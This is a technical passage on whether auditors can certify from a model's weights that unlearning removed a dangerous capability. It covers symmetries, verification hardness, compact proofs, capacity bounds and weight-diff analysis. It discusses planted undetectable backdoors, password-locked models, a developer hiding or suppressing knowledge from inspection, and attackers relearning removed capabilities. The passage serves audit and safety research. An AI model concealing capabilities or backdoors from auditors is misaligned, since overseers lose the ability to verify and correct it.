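Another symmetry involves the whole model's residual stream, which has 4,096 numbers at each position. Rotating the stream leaves the model's function unchanged if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates to match. Tran and colleagues credit this observation to Theus and others, and note that it holds strictly only with RMSNorm, the normalisation that Llama uses, which divides a vector by its overall size. (RMSNorm also multiplies each number by a learned weight, which first has to move into the next matrix.) This rotation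 adds about 8.4 million dimensions to the 4.7 million from the 32 layers, so the continuous symmetries account for roughly 13 million dimensions out of eight billion, or 0.2%. The fibre therefore contains an enormous number of copies of the model, but as far as anyone has shown, it extends in only a small fraction of the possible directions.

These equalities hold in exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding can produce small differences between the outputs of equivalent models.

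Models that compute the same function can respond very differently to further training. In the model y = abx, a small gradient step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b². The weights a = 2, b = 3 and a = 0.02, b = 300 both give y = 6x, but a² + b² is 13 for the first pair and about 90,000 for the second, so the same fine-tuning step would change the second model's function about 7,000 times as much. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) extends the point to transformers, where weight changes that preserve the function affect every standard training algorithm. Two models that give identical answers to every prompt can therefore need different amounts of training to relearn a capability.

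### Redundant neurons

Some networks have particular weight values that allow further changes without affecting the function. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any value, because nothing the neuron computes reaches the output. Stock and Gribonval (2021) point out in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability* that something similar happens when all the incoming weights are zero. The neuron then outputs a constant, which a bias in the next layer could supply instead.

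Duplicated neurons also let different weights compute the same function. If two neurons compute ReLU(2x + 1) and have outgoing weights 3 and 4, only the sum of the outgoing weights, 7, affects the output. They could equally be 10 and −3, or 7 and 0. With 7 and 0, the second neuron has no effect, so its incoming weights can take any value.

A network is reducible if a smaller one of the same type can compute the same function. Reducibility can connect reordered copies of a network that would otherwise be separate. Suppose a network has neurons A and B and a spare neuron C with zero outgoing weights. A and B can then swap places without the function ever changing. First, C's incoming weights change until they match A's, and A's outgoing weights gradually shift to C. A is now free to take B's incoming weights and then B's outgoing weights, which frees B to take over from C in the same way. Zhao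 and colleagues' survey of symmetries reports a general result by Şimşek and others that adding one neuron per layer to a tanh network with no redundant neurons joins all the reordered copies into a single connected set.

Large trained models may well have redundant or nearly redundant parts, and no uniqueness theorem applies to weights that have no effect on the output. Those weights could even encode dangerous knowledge that a few zero weights keep from affecting the output.

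### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Sussmann proved in 1992 that the obvious symmetries are the only ones for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no such redundancy. His theorem requires that no neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, that no neuron is constant, and that no two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. Two such networks that compute the same function must have the same number of neurons and can differ only in the neurons' order and signs. If a function needs n neurons, exactly 2ⁿ × n! settings of an n-neuron network compute it.

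Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks in 1994. If the weights satisfy certain generic conditions, the function determines the number of layers, the number of neurons in each layer, and the weights up to reordering and sign flips. One condition is that the biases in a layer must be non-zero and have different absolute values. Generic conditions exclude only a set of zero volume, so randomly chosen weights satisfy them with probability one.

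ReLU networks are harder. A ReLU neuron produces a bend in the function where its weighted sum crosses zero. The two-neuron network above bends at x = −½, where its slope rises by 6, and at x = 1, where it rises by 4. The position of a bend gives the ratio of the neuron's bias to its incoming weight, and the change in slope gives the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. Rescaling leaves both quantities unchanged, so this is as much as anyone could hope to recover. But the bend alone doesn't reveal on which side of it the neuron is active. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, reversing a neuron adds a straight-line term, and several of these terms can cancel. With two inputs x and y,

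ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y).

At x = 1, y = 2, both sides equal 3. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one side into the other. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call an equivalence like this a hidden symmetry.

The theorems on ReLU networks show that some weight settings are unique, but they don't cover all settings. Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output and whose input and hidden layers have at least two neurons. They proved that each such architecture has a region of weight settings whose only equivalents, among networks that satisfy a generic condition, are reordered and rescaled versions. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick found regions free of hidden symmetries in architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. In their experiments, hidden symmetries became rarer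 as networks got wider and more common as they got deeper.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed most of the restrictions on shape. They proved that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a region where each setting is unique among all possible settings, up to reordering and rescaling. In that region, the number of independent ways to change the function is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. "Most" in the title refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't establish that a typical trained network lies in the region.

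They also proved that removing redundant neurons doesn't guarantee uniqueness. Some deep ReLU networks can't be made smaller, yet one can vary their weights continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. These networks fill a region of positive volume in weight space, so randomly chosen weights have a nonzero chance of producing one.

Deng and colleagues instead studied which rules for changing weights preserve the function for every possible weight setting. They proved that for fully connected, convolutional and residual ReLU networks, the only such rules that are smooth in a strong sense are reordering and positive rescaling. This result is compatible with hidden symmetries, which preserve the function only for some weights.

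### How far the theorems reach into transformers

Tran and colleagues determined exactly when two single attention layers with RoPE compute the same function. If they do so on sequences of every length, the layers have the same number of heads and differ only by the order of the heads and the matrix changes described above. The theorem requires that each weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows and that no two heads compute their scores in the same way. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions. Nguyen and Montúfar obtained a similar result for attention with shared keys and values, but only without RoPE and for nearby weight settings.

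Neither result extends automatically to a whole transformer. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that a large network has no continuous symmetries beyond those of its parts if its function determines the function of each part. This condition can fail, for example when two matrices are multiplied with nothing in between. Nobody has shown that it holds for a deep transformer. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists the identifiability of deep non-linear attention models as an open problem, even for a simplified model with no MLP layers, skip connections or normalisation. Tran and colleagues know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. The 13 million dimensions counted for Llama are therefore a minimum.

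A model's function does constrain its last layer. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models behave the same and neither is degenerate, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). This is because each model computes its token scores by multiplying those activations by a fixed matrix, a step that can be reversed when the matrix has full rank. Earlier layers have no comparable guarantee. Researchers who look for circuits face a related problem, since several explanations can fit one model.

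### Matching neurons

Software can usually detect quickly when one network is a copy of another with its neurons reordered. Suppose we describe each neuron by its incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight. Model A has neurons (2, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 4), and model B has neurons (1.1, −0.9, 4) and (2, 1.1, 2.9). Comparing the neurons in saved order gives a total squared distance of 12.04. Swapping B's neurons reduces it to 0.04, so the models are nearly the same.

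Matching the neurons of two layers is an assignment problem, like allocating workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best match without trying every order, in a number of steps that grows with n³, where n is the number of neurons in each layer. For 14,336 neurons, n³ is about 3 × 10¹², which is feasible, unlike a search through 10^53,000 orders. Ainsworth and others (2023) used this approach to align whole networks, comparing either the neurons' weights or their activations on the same inputs. In ReLU networks, one can first remove differences in scale by setting the length of every neuron's incoming weight vector to one. Deep networks are harder to align because the order chosen in one layer changes how the weights of the next layer line up.

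Tran and colleagues pair up attention heads by comparing two matrix products that S does not change: the product of the query and key matrices, and the product of the value and output matrices. They then look for the S that brings the individual matrices closest together.

To test the method, the researchers retrained the first attention layer of small image and text models from different random starts, then averaged the weights of pairs of these models. Without alignment, an averaged model usually performs much worse than the two it came from. In six-layer models, alignment reduced this loss to between 7% and 12% of its original size. However, when they retrained entire models on large datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103, no alignment they tried eliminated the loss.

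This failure has two possible explanations. The method may have missed the best alignment, and Tran and colleagues note that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one. Alternatively, the models may compute different functions, as separately trained models normally do, and matching can only remove differences due to symmetry.

### Every input or a finite test

The uniqueness theorems assume that two networks agree on every input, or at least throughout a continuous region of inputs. Agreement on a finite list of inputs is a far weaker condition. For example, 3·ReLU(x) and 3·ReLU(x) + 100·ReLU(x − 3) both give 3, 6 and 9 at x = 1, 2 and 3, but at x = 4 the first gives 12 and the second gives 112. The password-locked model in the previous section is a larger example of how networks can agree on a finite set of inputs and differ on others.

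Counting equations shows how many models can give the same results on a test. Suppose an auditor records the exact probabilities that a model gives to the four options of each of WMDP's 3,668 questions. The four probabilities sum to one, so each question supplies three independent numbers, or 11,004 in total. Requiring another model with eight billion weights to match them imposes 11,004 equations. Near almost any weight setting, the solutions form a set with at least eight billion minus 11,004 dimensions, compared with 13 million for the known symmetries that preserve every output. Requiring only the same test score is an even looser constraint, because if there are no ties between options, any sufficiently small change to the weights leaves the chosen answers unchanged.

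*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives a test for whether a finite sample determines a network's weights, up to rescaling, among nearby settings. Like Rothenberg's test, it computes how each output in the sample responds to small changes in the weights and finds the rank of the resulting matrix. A fully connected ReLU network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 weights and biases and three rescalings, so the rank must be ten, which requires at least ten outputs in the sample.

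If two networks agree throughout a region of inputs, that can be enough to show that they agree everywhere. In *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2023), the same three researchers give conditions under which two ReLU networks that match on part of the input space must have the same weights up to reordering and rescaling, and so must match on all of it. The pair of networks above shows why conditions are needed. They agree for every x up to 3 but differ beyond it, because the extra neuron bends at x = 3 and is inactive below that point.

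Even then, the two models' outputs have to match exactly. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a result by Petersen and others that a sequence of networks can have outputs that get ever closer to zero while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit. Such sequences exist for any architecture with at least three neurons in its first hidden layer and any activation function in practical use. A network with all its weights set to zero also outputs zero, so two models can give almost identical answers with weights that are arbitrarily far apart.

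## What non-identifiability does and does not prevent an auditor from concluding

One could argue that inspecting weights will never certify that a capability is gone, because countless weight settings can produce the same behaviour. This argument has four premises.

1. Many different weight settings give the same behaviour.
2. An audit looks for known ways in which weights can produce a capability.
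3. If the audit finds none of them, the weights may still produce the capability in some other way.
4. A certificate of absence has to exclude every way.

The first premise is true, but the argument depends much more on the other three.

### From weights to behaviour

Non-identifiability limits what anyone can infer from behaviour, so it is an obstacle for an auditor who has only API access and wants to know how the model works inside. In the earlier model y = abx, we can learn only the product ab from data, but anyone who has a and b can multiply them. Similarly, an auditor with a copy of the weights has what determines every output, even though other weights would give the same outputs.

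Symmetries could still mislead an auditor who expected to find knowledge in a fixed place, such as a particular neuron in layer 12, but some symmetries are easy to remove. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, includes a ten-weight network whose task is to identify the smaller of two numbers. The researchers rescaled its neurons so that every input weight was +1 or −1, which doesn't change the function the network computes. From the rescaled weights, they worked out that the network gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong, very close to the error rate they measured.

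They also more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432, despite substantial effort. Rescaling was no harder in the larger network, and it helped them work out what several of the 16 neurons compute. Most of the others have too many connections for the same approach to work. The obstacle was complexity, which would remain even if each function had only one possible set of weights.

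### One input and every input

Computing a model's reply to one prompt is easy, but a certificate that the model never shows a dangerous capability must cover every permitted prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs would, in the worst case, have to try essentially all possible prompts.

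An auditor who has the weights can reason about whole regions of inputs at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes in measurements such as distance and speed. Once we fix which neurons are active and which output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly determine whether it can give a forbidden output. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of states. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by fixing a neuron's state only when it has to. It proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. That result covers infinitely many inputs, so a large number of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof.

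Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that is quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let p, q and r be inputs that equal 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

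equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. To say that p must be false, we replace p with 1 − p. A network can compute one such term for each of 50 conditions and add them up. Asking whether it can ever output 50 is the same as asking whether all 50 conditions can hold together, and nobody knows a method that answers this quickly for every set of conditions.

If some input brings out the dangerous capability, anyone can confirm this by running the model on that input. Certifying that the capability is gone requires showing that no such input exists, and as far as anyone knows, there may be no short proof of that.

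Exact verification can be hard even for small or shallow networks. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs is linear on each of up to about nᵈ regions. Checking them one by one takes on the order of 10¹⁰ steps for 100 neurons and five inputs, and 10²⁰ for ten inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard assumption about logic puzzles, no method does essentially better in the worst case. The hard cases also don't depend on finely tuned weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) adds a little random noise to every weight of the hardest networks and proves, again under a standard assumption, that no exact method would be fast on all the resulting networks.

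There are similar results for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines the problem of deciding whether any text makes a transformer encoder, which classifies text instead of continuing it, give a chosen answer. If the text can be of any length and the arithmetic is idealised, no algorithm can always decide this. If the length is limited, as it is for any real model, an algorithm exists, but the problem is NP-complete or harder, depending on how one writes the limit. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that no fast algorithm can decide, in general, whether two transformers with a simplified form of attention and no limit on length accept the same texts. So even an auditor with both sets of weights may be unable to tell whether two models compute the same function.

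Resistance is harder to verify than silence because it covers every permitted change to the weights as well as every permitted input. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, analysed claims of this form to determine whether faults in a computer's memory could make a network unsafe. Each neuron's weighted sum is linear in the unknown values when the weights are fixed, but if the weights can vary too, the network multiplies unknowns by unknowns, which today's exact verifiers can't handle. Wurm proved that letting the weights vary puts the problem in a class that computer scientists believe is harder, even if each weight can change only a tiny amount. The proof requires some weights to be used in more than one place, as they normally are in a transformer, which applies the same matrices at every token.

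Looking for a planted password also appears to be harder than checking ordinary inputs. The auditor has to determine whether any trigger exists that works on every input it is attached to. According to Wurm, the auditor can't always do this with a limited number of calls to an ordinary verifier, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

These theorems concern the worst case. They show that no method is fast on every network, but a particular network may be easy, and Soltanalian says the noise result doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) compares this to software, where no procedure can decide for every program whether it is correct, yet engineers have proved the core of one operating system correct. An auditor likewise needs a proof about only one model. The practical obstacle is scale. The aircraft networks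 had 300 neurons, while Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 in its MLP layers alone, and all of them run again for every token.

Inspection may also fail if the developer is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, for some simple kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the weights. The theorem is about deliberate concealment, and it doesn't imply that an honest but incomplete attempt at unlearning would hide knowledge equally well.

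### Same outputs, different relearning costs

When a certificate concerns relearning, the fact that many weight settings compute the same function is a reason to inspect the weights. The example below is not from the literature, but readers can check it by hand.

The network f(x) = a·ReLU(wx) has one neuron and two weights. In network A, a = 0 and w = 1, while in network B, both weights are 0. Both networks output zero for every x, so no set of prompts can tell them apart. Suppose an attacker then trains each of them to output 1 when x = 1, using the loss ½(f(1) − 1)².

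The error is e = f(1) − 1. The gradient for a is e × ReLU(w), and the gradient for w is e × a as long as w is positive. The step size is 0.5, so each training step subtracts half of each weight's gradient from that weight. At the start, e is −1 in both networks. In network A, the gradient for a is −1 and the gradient for w is 0, so a rises to 0.5 and w doesn't move. The error is then −0.5, and the second step raises a to 0.75 and w to 1.125. In network B, both gradients are zero because each is a product with a zero factor.

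| | Start (a, w) | After one step | After two steps | Output at x = 1 after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, 1.125) | 0.84 |
| Network B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Network B would stay at zero however long it was trained, partly because it starts at exactly zero. If the attacker first nudged both of its weights to 0.01, the output would pass 0.84 at the thirteenth step. An attacker could also set w to 1 by hand and then continue as with network A. But regardless of the training method, the nearest weights that give the right output at x = 1 are 0.82 away from network A's weights and 1.41 away from network B's. An attacker who could move the weights a total distance of at most 1 could therefore produce the right output in network A but not in network B.

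How much training a network needs to relearn a capability therefore depends on its weights, not just on the function it computes. In network A, the neuron still responds to x and only its connection to the output is missing, which is a simple case of suppression. Network B has lost both parts. An auditor who can only send prompts has no evidence about which kind of model is behind the API, but an auditor with the weights can see the difference directly or measure it by fine-tuning. In a large model, the missing connection is unlikely to be a single zero, so it would be much harder to find by reading the weights.

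We can prove in one line that network A outputs zero on every input, since anything multiplied by zero is zero, but the network relearns most of the task in two training steps.

The uniqueness theorems do not apply to a network with a capability that has been completely cut off. They exclude reducible networks, and such a network is always reducible because deleting the cut-off part would leave its function unchanged. If the theorems did apply, a model that provably computes the same function as a never-taught model would also have the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling. The two should then be equally hard to teach once the auditor has allowed for differences in scale.

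### Proofs that allow for unknown mechanisms

In much interpretability work, researchers form an idea of how a model might represent something, then check whether it does. If an auditor does this and finds nothing, the model may still use a mechanism the auditor didn't think of. But an auditor can also assume the worst about everything left unexplained and still prove something useful.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers from different random starts to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers analyzed one model and found that its head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to.

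They then wrote programs that compute, from a model's weights, a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. They proved that this holds for any weights, even if the model doesn't work the way they think. If their explanation is wrong or incomplete, the program returns a lower number, because it gives the unexplained parts the values that would reduce accuracy most.

| Proof | What the program does | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
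|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Analyses attention and copying separately, using cases with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses the explanation of how attention works | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The same proof strategies worked on all 151 models even though the models' weights differed, so non-identifiability alone does not rule out proofs from weights. The table also shows that the guarantee weakens quickly as the proofs get shorter. Each simplification leaves a small error, and unless it is known how the errors combine, the proof has to assume the worst case. One crude version guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy.

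These are lower limits on how well a model does something, while a certificate of absence needs an upper limit. In principle the method can provide one, because it works for any exactly defined score, including a model's failure rate. But the limit would still apply to an average over inputs. A guarantee of 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 exceptions among the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker needs only one. The score is also hard to define exactly for a dangerous capability. Finding the largest of four numbers has an exact definition, but nobody has written down precisely which texts would help someone make a pathogen.

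Compact proofs can also show that an explanation is incomplete. Two earlier teams had explained differently how small networks learn to combine rearrangements of a set of objects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) couldn't get a useful guarantee from either explanation. Using their own, they guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on rearrangements of five objects, with a proof that ran three times faster than brute force. The guarantee was weaker for the other 55%.

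People had to write all these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work using a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. The researchers tested the method on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. It produced meaningful guarantees within a single MLP layer, but the errors were too large to give a meaningful guarantee for the whole model.

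Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran into the same limit when they tried to verify an interpretability tool. Sparse autoencoders are networks that re-express a model's activations as a short list of readable features, so an auditor who relies on one is inspecting a stand-in for the model. Ladner and Althoff proved bounds on how far the autoencoder could drift from GPT-2's activations when words were replaced with synonyms. Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proven bound by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features, perhaps because GPT-2 itself reacts strongly to synonyms. They analysed one layer at a time, since current verifiers can't handle the whole model.

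Estimates from weights are easier to get than proofs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), also from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any examples, using less computation than sampling. So far the method applies only to untrained networks, whose weights are random. ARC says it would be a major breakthrough if an estimate from the weights even matched random sampling for the trained network with 432 weights.

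### Certificates that leave something open

A proof of silence or resistance has to rule out every mechanism that could make the claim false, but a certificate of test failure or of a clean history doesn't. A certificate with a known error rate doesn't have to rule out every mechanism either. Similarly, trials have shown how often some blood tests miss a disease, so doctors can rely on them even though they are imperfect.

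A certificate can also cover fewer inputs. *BEAVER* (2025) computes proven limits on the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt will break a stated rule, accounting for every possible response. With the same computing budget, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling-based method. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also gives formal limits on the probability of harmful output. Such limits can cover rare responses that ordinary testing would miss, which is useful when the dangerous prompts are known. But a limit for one prompt doesn't cover other prompts, or the same prompt after the model is fine-tuned.

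The impossibility argument does succeed against one common kind of claim. An auditor who searches for known mechanisms and finds none can't certify silence or resistance without knowing the search's error rate. This would be true even if only one set of weights could implement each function, because the auditor might still not recognise the mechanism in those weights.

### Counting bits

A capacity argument rules out every way a model could store a given amount of information, including ways nobody has thought of. If a model has a million weights stored in 16 bits each, they hold at most 16 million bits, or two megabytes, whatever values training gives them. An auditor can therefore be certain, without inspecting the weights, that the model doesn't contain a gigabyte of random records.

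In practice, models store less than this limit. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured how many artificial facts models of different sizes could learn, and found a maximum of about 2 bits per weight, even when the researchers stored each weight in 8 bits. By their estimate, a model with seven billion weights could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights. Some of the training data was random, so the models could only memorise it. The amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

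These figures are averages for particular architectures and training methods, so only the storage limit amounts to proof. Counting helps only when the forbidden material is large compared with the model. A 3,000-word recipe has about 18,000 characters, or 144,000 bits as plain text. At 2 bits per weight, it would fill 72,000 weights, or 0.0009% of an eight-billion-weight model. To exclude it by counting, an auditor would have to show that other knowledge leaves fewer than 144,000 of the model's 16 billion bits free. The auditor would need to measure both the capacity and the contents to within about one part in 100,000, but published estimates of capacity alone differ by a factor of almost two. The recipe could also take up far less space, since a model that already stores ordinary laboratory chemistry would need to add only the unusual steps.

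## Comparing a model's weights before and after removal

If the "before" file is genuine, the difference between a model's weights before and after unlearning (the weight diff) is a complete record of what the developer changed. Researchers can now learn a good deal from weight diffs, including the topic of a fine-tune and the secret phrase that activates a hidden behaviour. But a capability depends on all of the model's current weights, which are the old weights plus the diff, and the old weights usually make up nearly all of that sum.

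### From a subtraction to a list of words

Let W be one of the matrices that write to the residual stream, and let ΔW be W after removal minus W before. The simplest measurement is the size of ΔW, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It can be tiny relative to W. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) reports that the diff from an ordinary fine-tune of a small language model was 0.06% to 0.11% of the size of the original weights.

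Size alone doesn't reveal what changed. For that, researchers use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction that the change adds to the stream when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. The u's are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, and so are the v's. The strongest piece comes first, and the number of pieces is the rank of the diff. A LoRA adapter with a thin side of 8 gives at most 8 pieces, while full fine-tuning can give thousands.

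Suppose ΔW has the rows (3, −0.08) and (4, 0.06). Its first piece has σ₁ = 5, u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₁ = (1, 0), and its second has σ₂ = 0.1, u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and v₂ = (0, 1). The rank is 2, but the first piece accounts for 99.96% of ΔW's squared size. For the input (2, 1), the change adds 2 × 5 × u₁ + 1 × 0.1 × u₂ = (5.92, 8.06) to the stream, almost all of it along u₁.

To find which words u₁ affects most, the auditor can multiply it by the model's final matrix, which turns the stream into token scores. If that matrix has the row (0.5, 0.9) for "whale", the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02. A row of (0.8, −0.6) for "table" gives a score of 0. The change therefore moves the model toward "whale" or away from it. The auditor can't tell which from the decomposition, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the piece unchanged. Auditors therefore rank the words for both u and −u.

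Researchers call this readout the logit lens. It treats a direction from the middle of the model as if the later layers did not change it. A newer readout, the J-lens, first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how, on average over ordinary text, a small change at that layer alters the residual stream at the end of the model.

Auditors can also compare individual neurons, since each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1%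 or fewer of the cases sampled. An auditor can therefore label a neuron by the word it adds, then check how its activation differs between the models before and after removal.

### What follows from a diff with certainty

Some conclusions from a diff are provable, mostly about what the developer left unchanged. If every entry is zero, the developer removed nothing. If the diff is zero in the token embeddings and the first 20 layers of a 32-layer model, the activations after layer 20 are the same as before on every input. They still carry any information about the forbidden subject that they carried before, no matter how much the model's answers have changed.

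A low rank also limits what a change can do directly. If a matrix takes 16,384-dimensional inputs, a rank-one change doesn't alter its output for any input perpendicular to v₁, and those inputs span 16,383 of the 16,384 dimensions.

These proofs can show that a removal was incomplete, but no equivalent proof shows that it was complete, because the knowledge could survive in altered form even if the weights in every layer changed a lot.

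Anyone with both files can undo the removal by subtracting the diff or simply using the old file. The more realistic concern is an attacker who has only the new one. A ROME edit adds the product of one column and one row to a single matrix, so an attacker who works out that column and row can reverse the edit. Youssef and colleagues (2025) traced and reversed rank-one edits like this. If a developer used such an edit to hide a fact and an attacker could reverse it, the fact counts as suppressed under the definition used here.

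### Distance from a retrained model

Unlearning aims to produce a model like one that was never taught the capability. An auditor can't check this by measuring how close the unlearned weights are to those of a never-taught model, because training involves random choices. Retraining with a different seed, the number from which a computer generates those choices, gives different weights.

Suppose the original model and a model never taught the forbidden knowledge come from separate training runs and have unrelated weights of the same overall size, which we set to 1. Unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the two models are about √2, or 1.414, apart. If unlearning moves the original weights by 0.001, roughly as much as Khilar's ordinary fine-tunes, the unlearned model will be between 1.413 and 1.415 from the never-taught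 one, whether it lost all of the forbidden knowledge or none of it. A second never-taught model, trained with another seed, would also be about 1.414 from the first, so a test that required closeness would reject a model that never had the knowledge.

Matching neurons removes the part of this distance that comes from their order, but the weights of separately trained models remain far apart. Reusing the original seed may not help much either, because leaving out the forbidden text changes the weights from the first missing document onwards, and later training can amplify the difference. An auditor who has a model that was never taught the capability learns more by comparing how quickly the two models learn it, which doesn't require their weights to be similar.

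### Distance from the original model

The original model is a better reference point because the unlearned model started from it. Siddiqui and colleagues found that two comparisons with the original weights predicted how well an unlearned image classifier would resist relearning.

Unlearned classifiers were more resistant when their weights had moved farther from the original model's, measured by straight-line distance, or when a barrier separated the two models. To check for a barrier, a researcher mixes the two models' weights in varying proportions, from all original to all unlearned, and measures the loss of each mixture. The models are linearly connected if the loss stays low throughout, and there is a barrier if it rises in between.

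The two-weight networks in the previous section fit this pattern. Suppose both came from an original with a = 1 and w = 1, which gives the right output at x = 1. Network A, with weights (0, 1), is a distance of 1 from the original. Network B, with weights (0, 0), is 1.41 away and was also harder to teach.

This is one of the few weight comparisons that concern removal and not just change. But it is a correlation found in image classifiers, and a developer could easily produce a misleading result. In the model y = abx, the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give y = 6x. They are 7.2 apart, and there is a barrier between them because the halfway point, (0, 0), outputs zero for every x. Yet both relearn at the same speed, which depends on a² + b², and that is 13 for each. In a large model, a developer could get the same effect by reordering the neurons. A model whose knowledge was only suppressed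 would then be far from the original, probably with a barrier between them, but the knowledge would be no harder to restore. An auditor would have to match the neurons before measuring. Even then, a developer could add distance by changing weights that have no effect on the output.

### Finding the topic of a change

Most research on weight diffs aims to identify what a fine-tune was about. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), Zhong and Raghunathan took the top singular vectors of the diffs in the matrices that write to the residual stream. They recorded how closely activations on harmless prompts aligned with each vector, then flagged any prompt whose alignment fell outside the usual range. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that this method caught up to 100% of prompts containing a backdoor's trigger, with a false-alarm rate below 1%.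 A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Khilar reports that the detection rate ranged from 56% to 100% across models.

The same vectors revealed which topics a model had unlearned. This gives an auditor evidence that the developer targeted the right subject. It also suggests that the model still treats that subject differently from others, which requires recognising it. But recognising a text about viruses takes far less knowledge than writing one, so this falls well short of showing that the dangerous knowledge survived.

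Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject also changes its activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning, and could identify the subject of the fine-tune from the differences.

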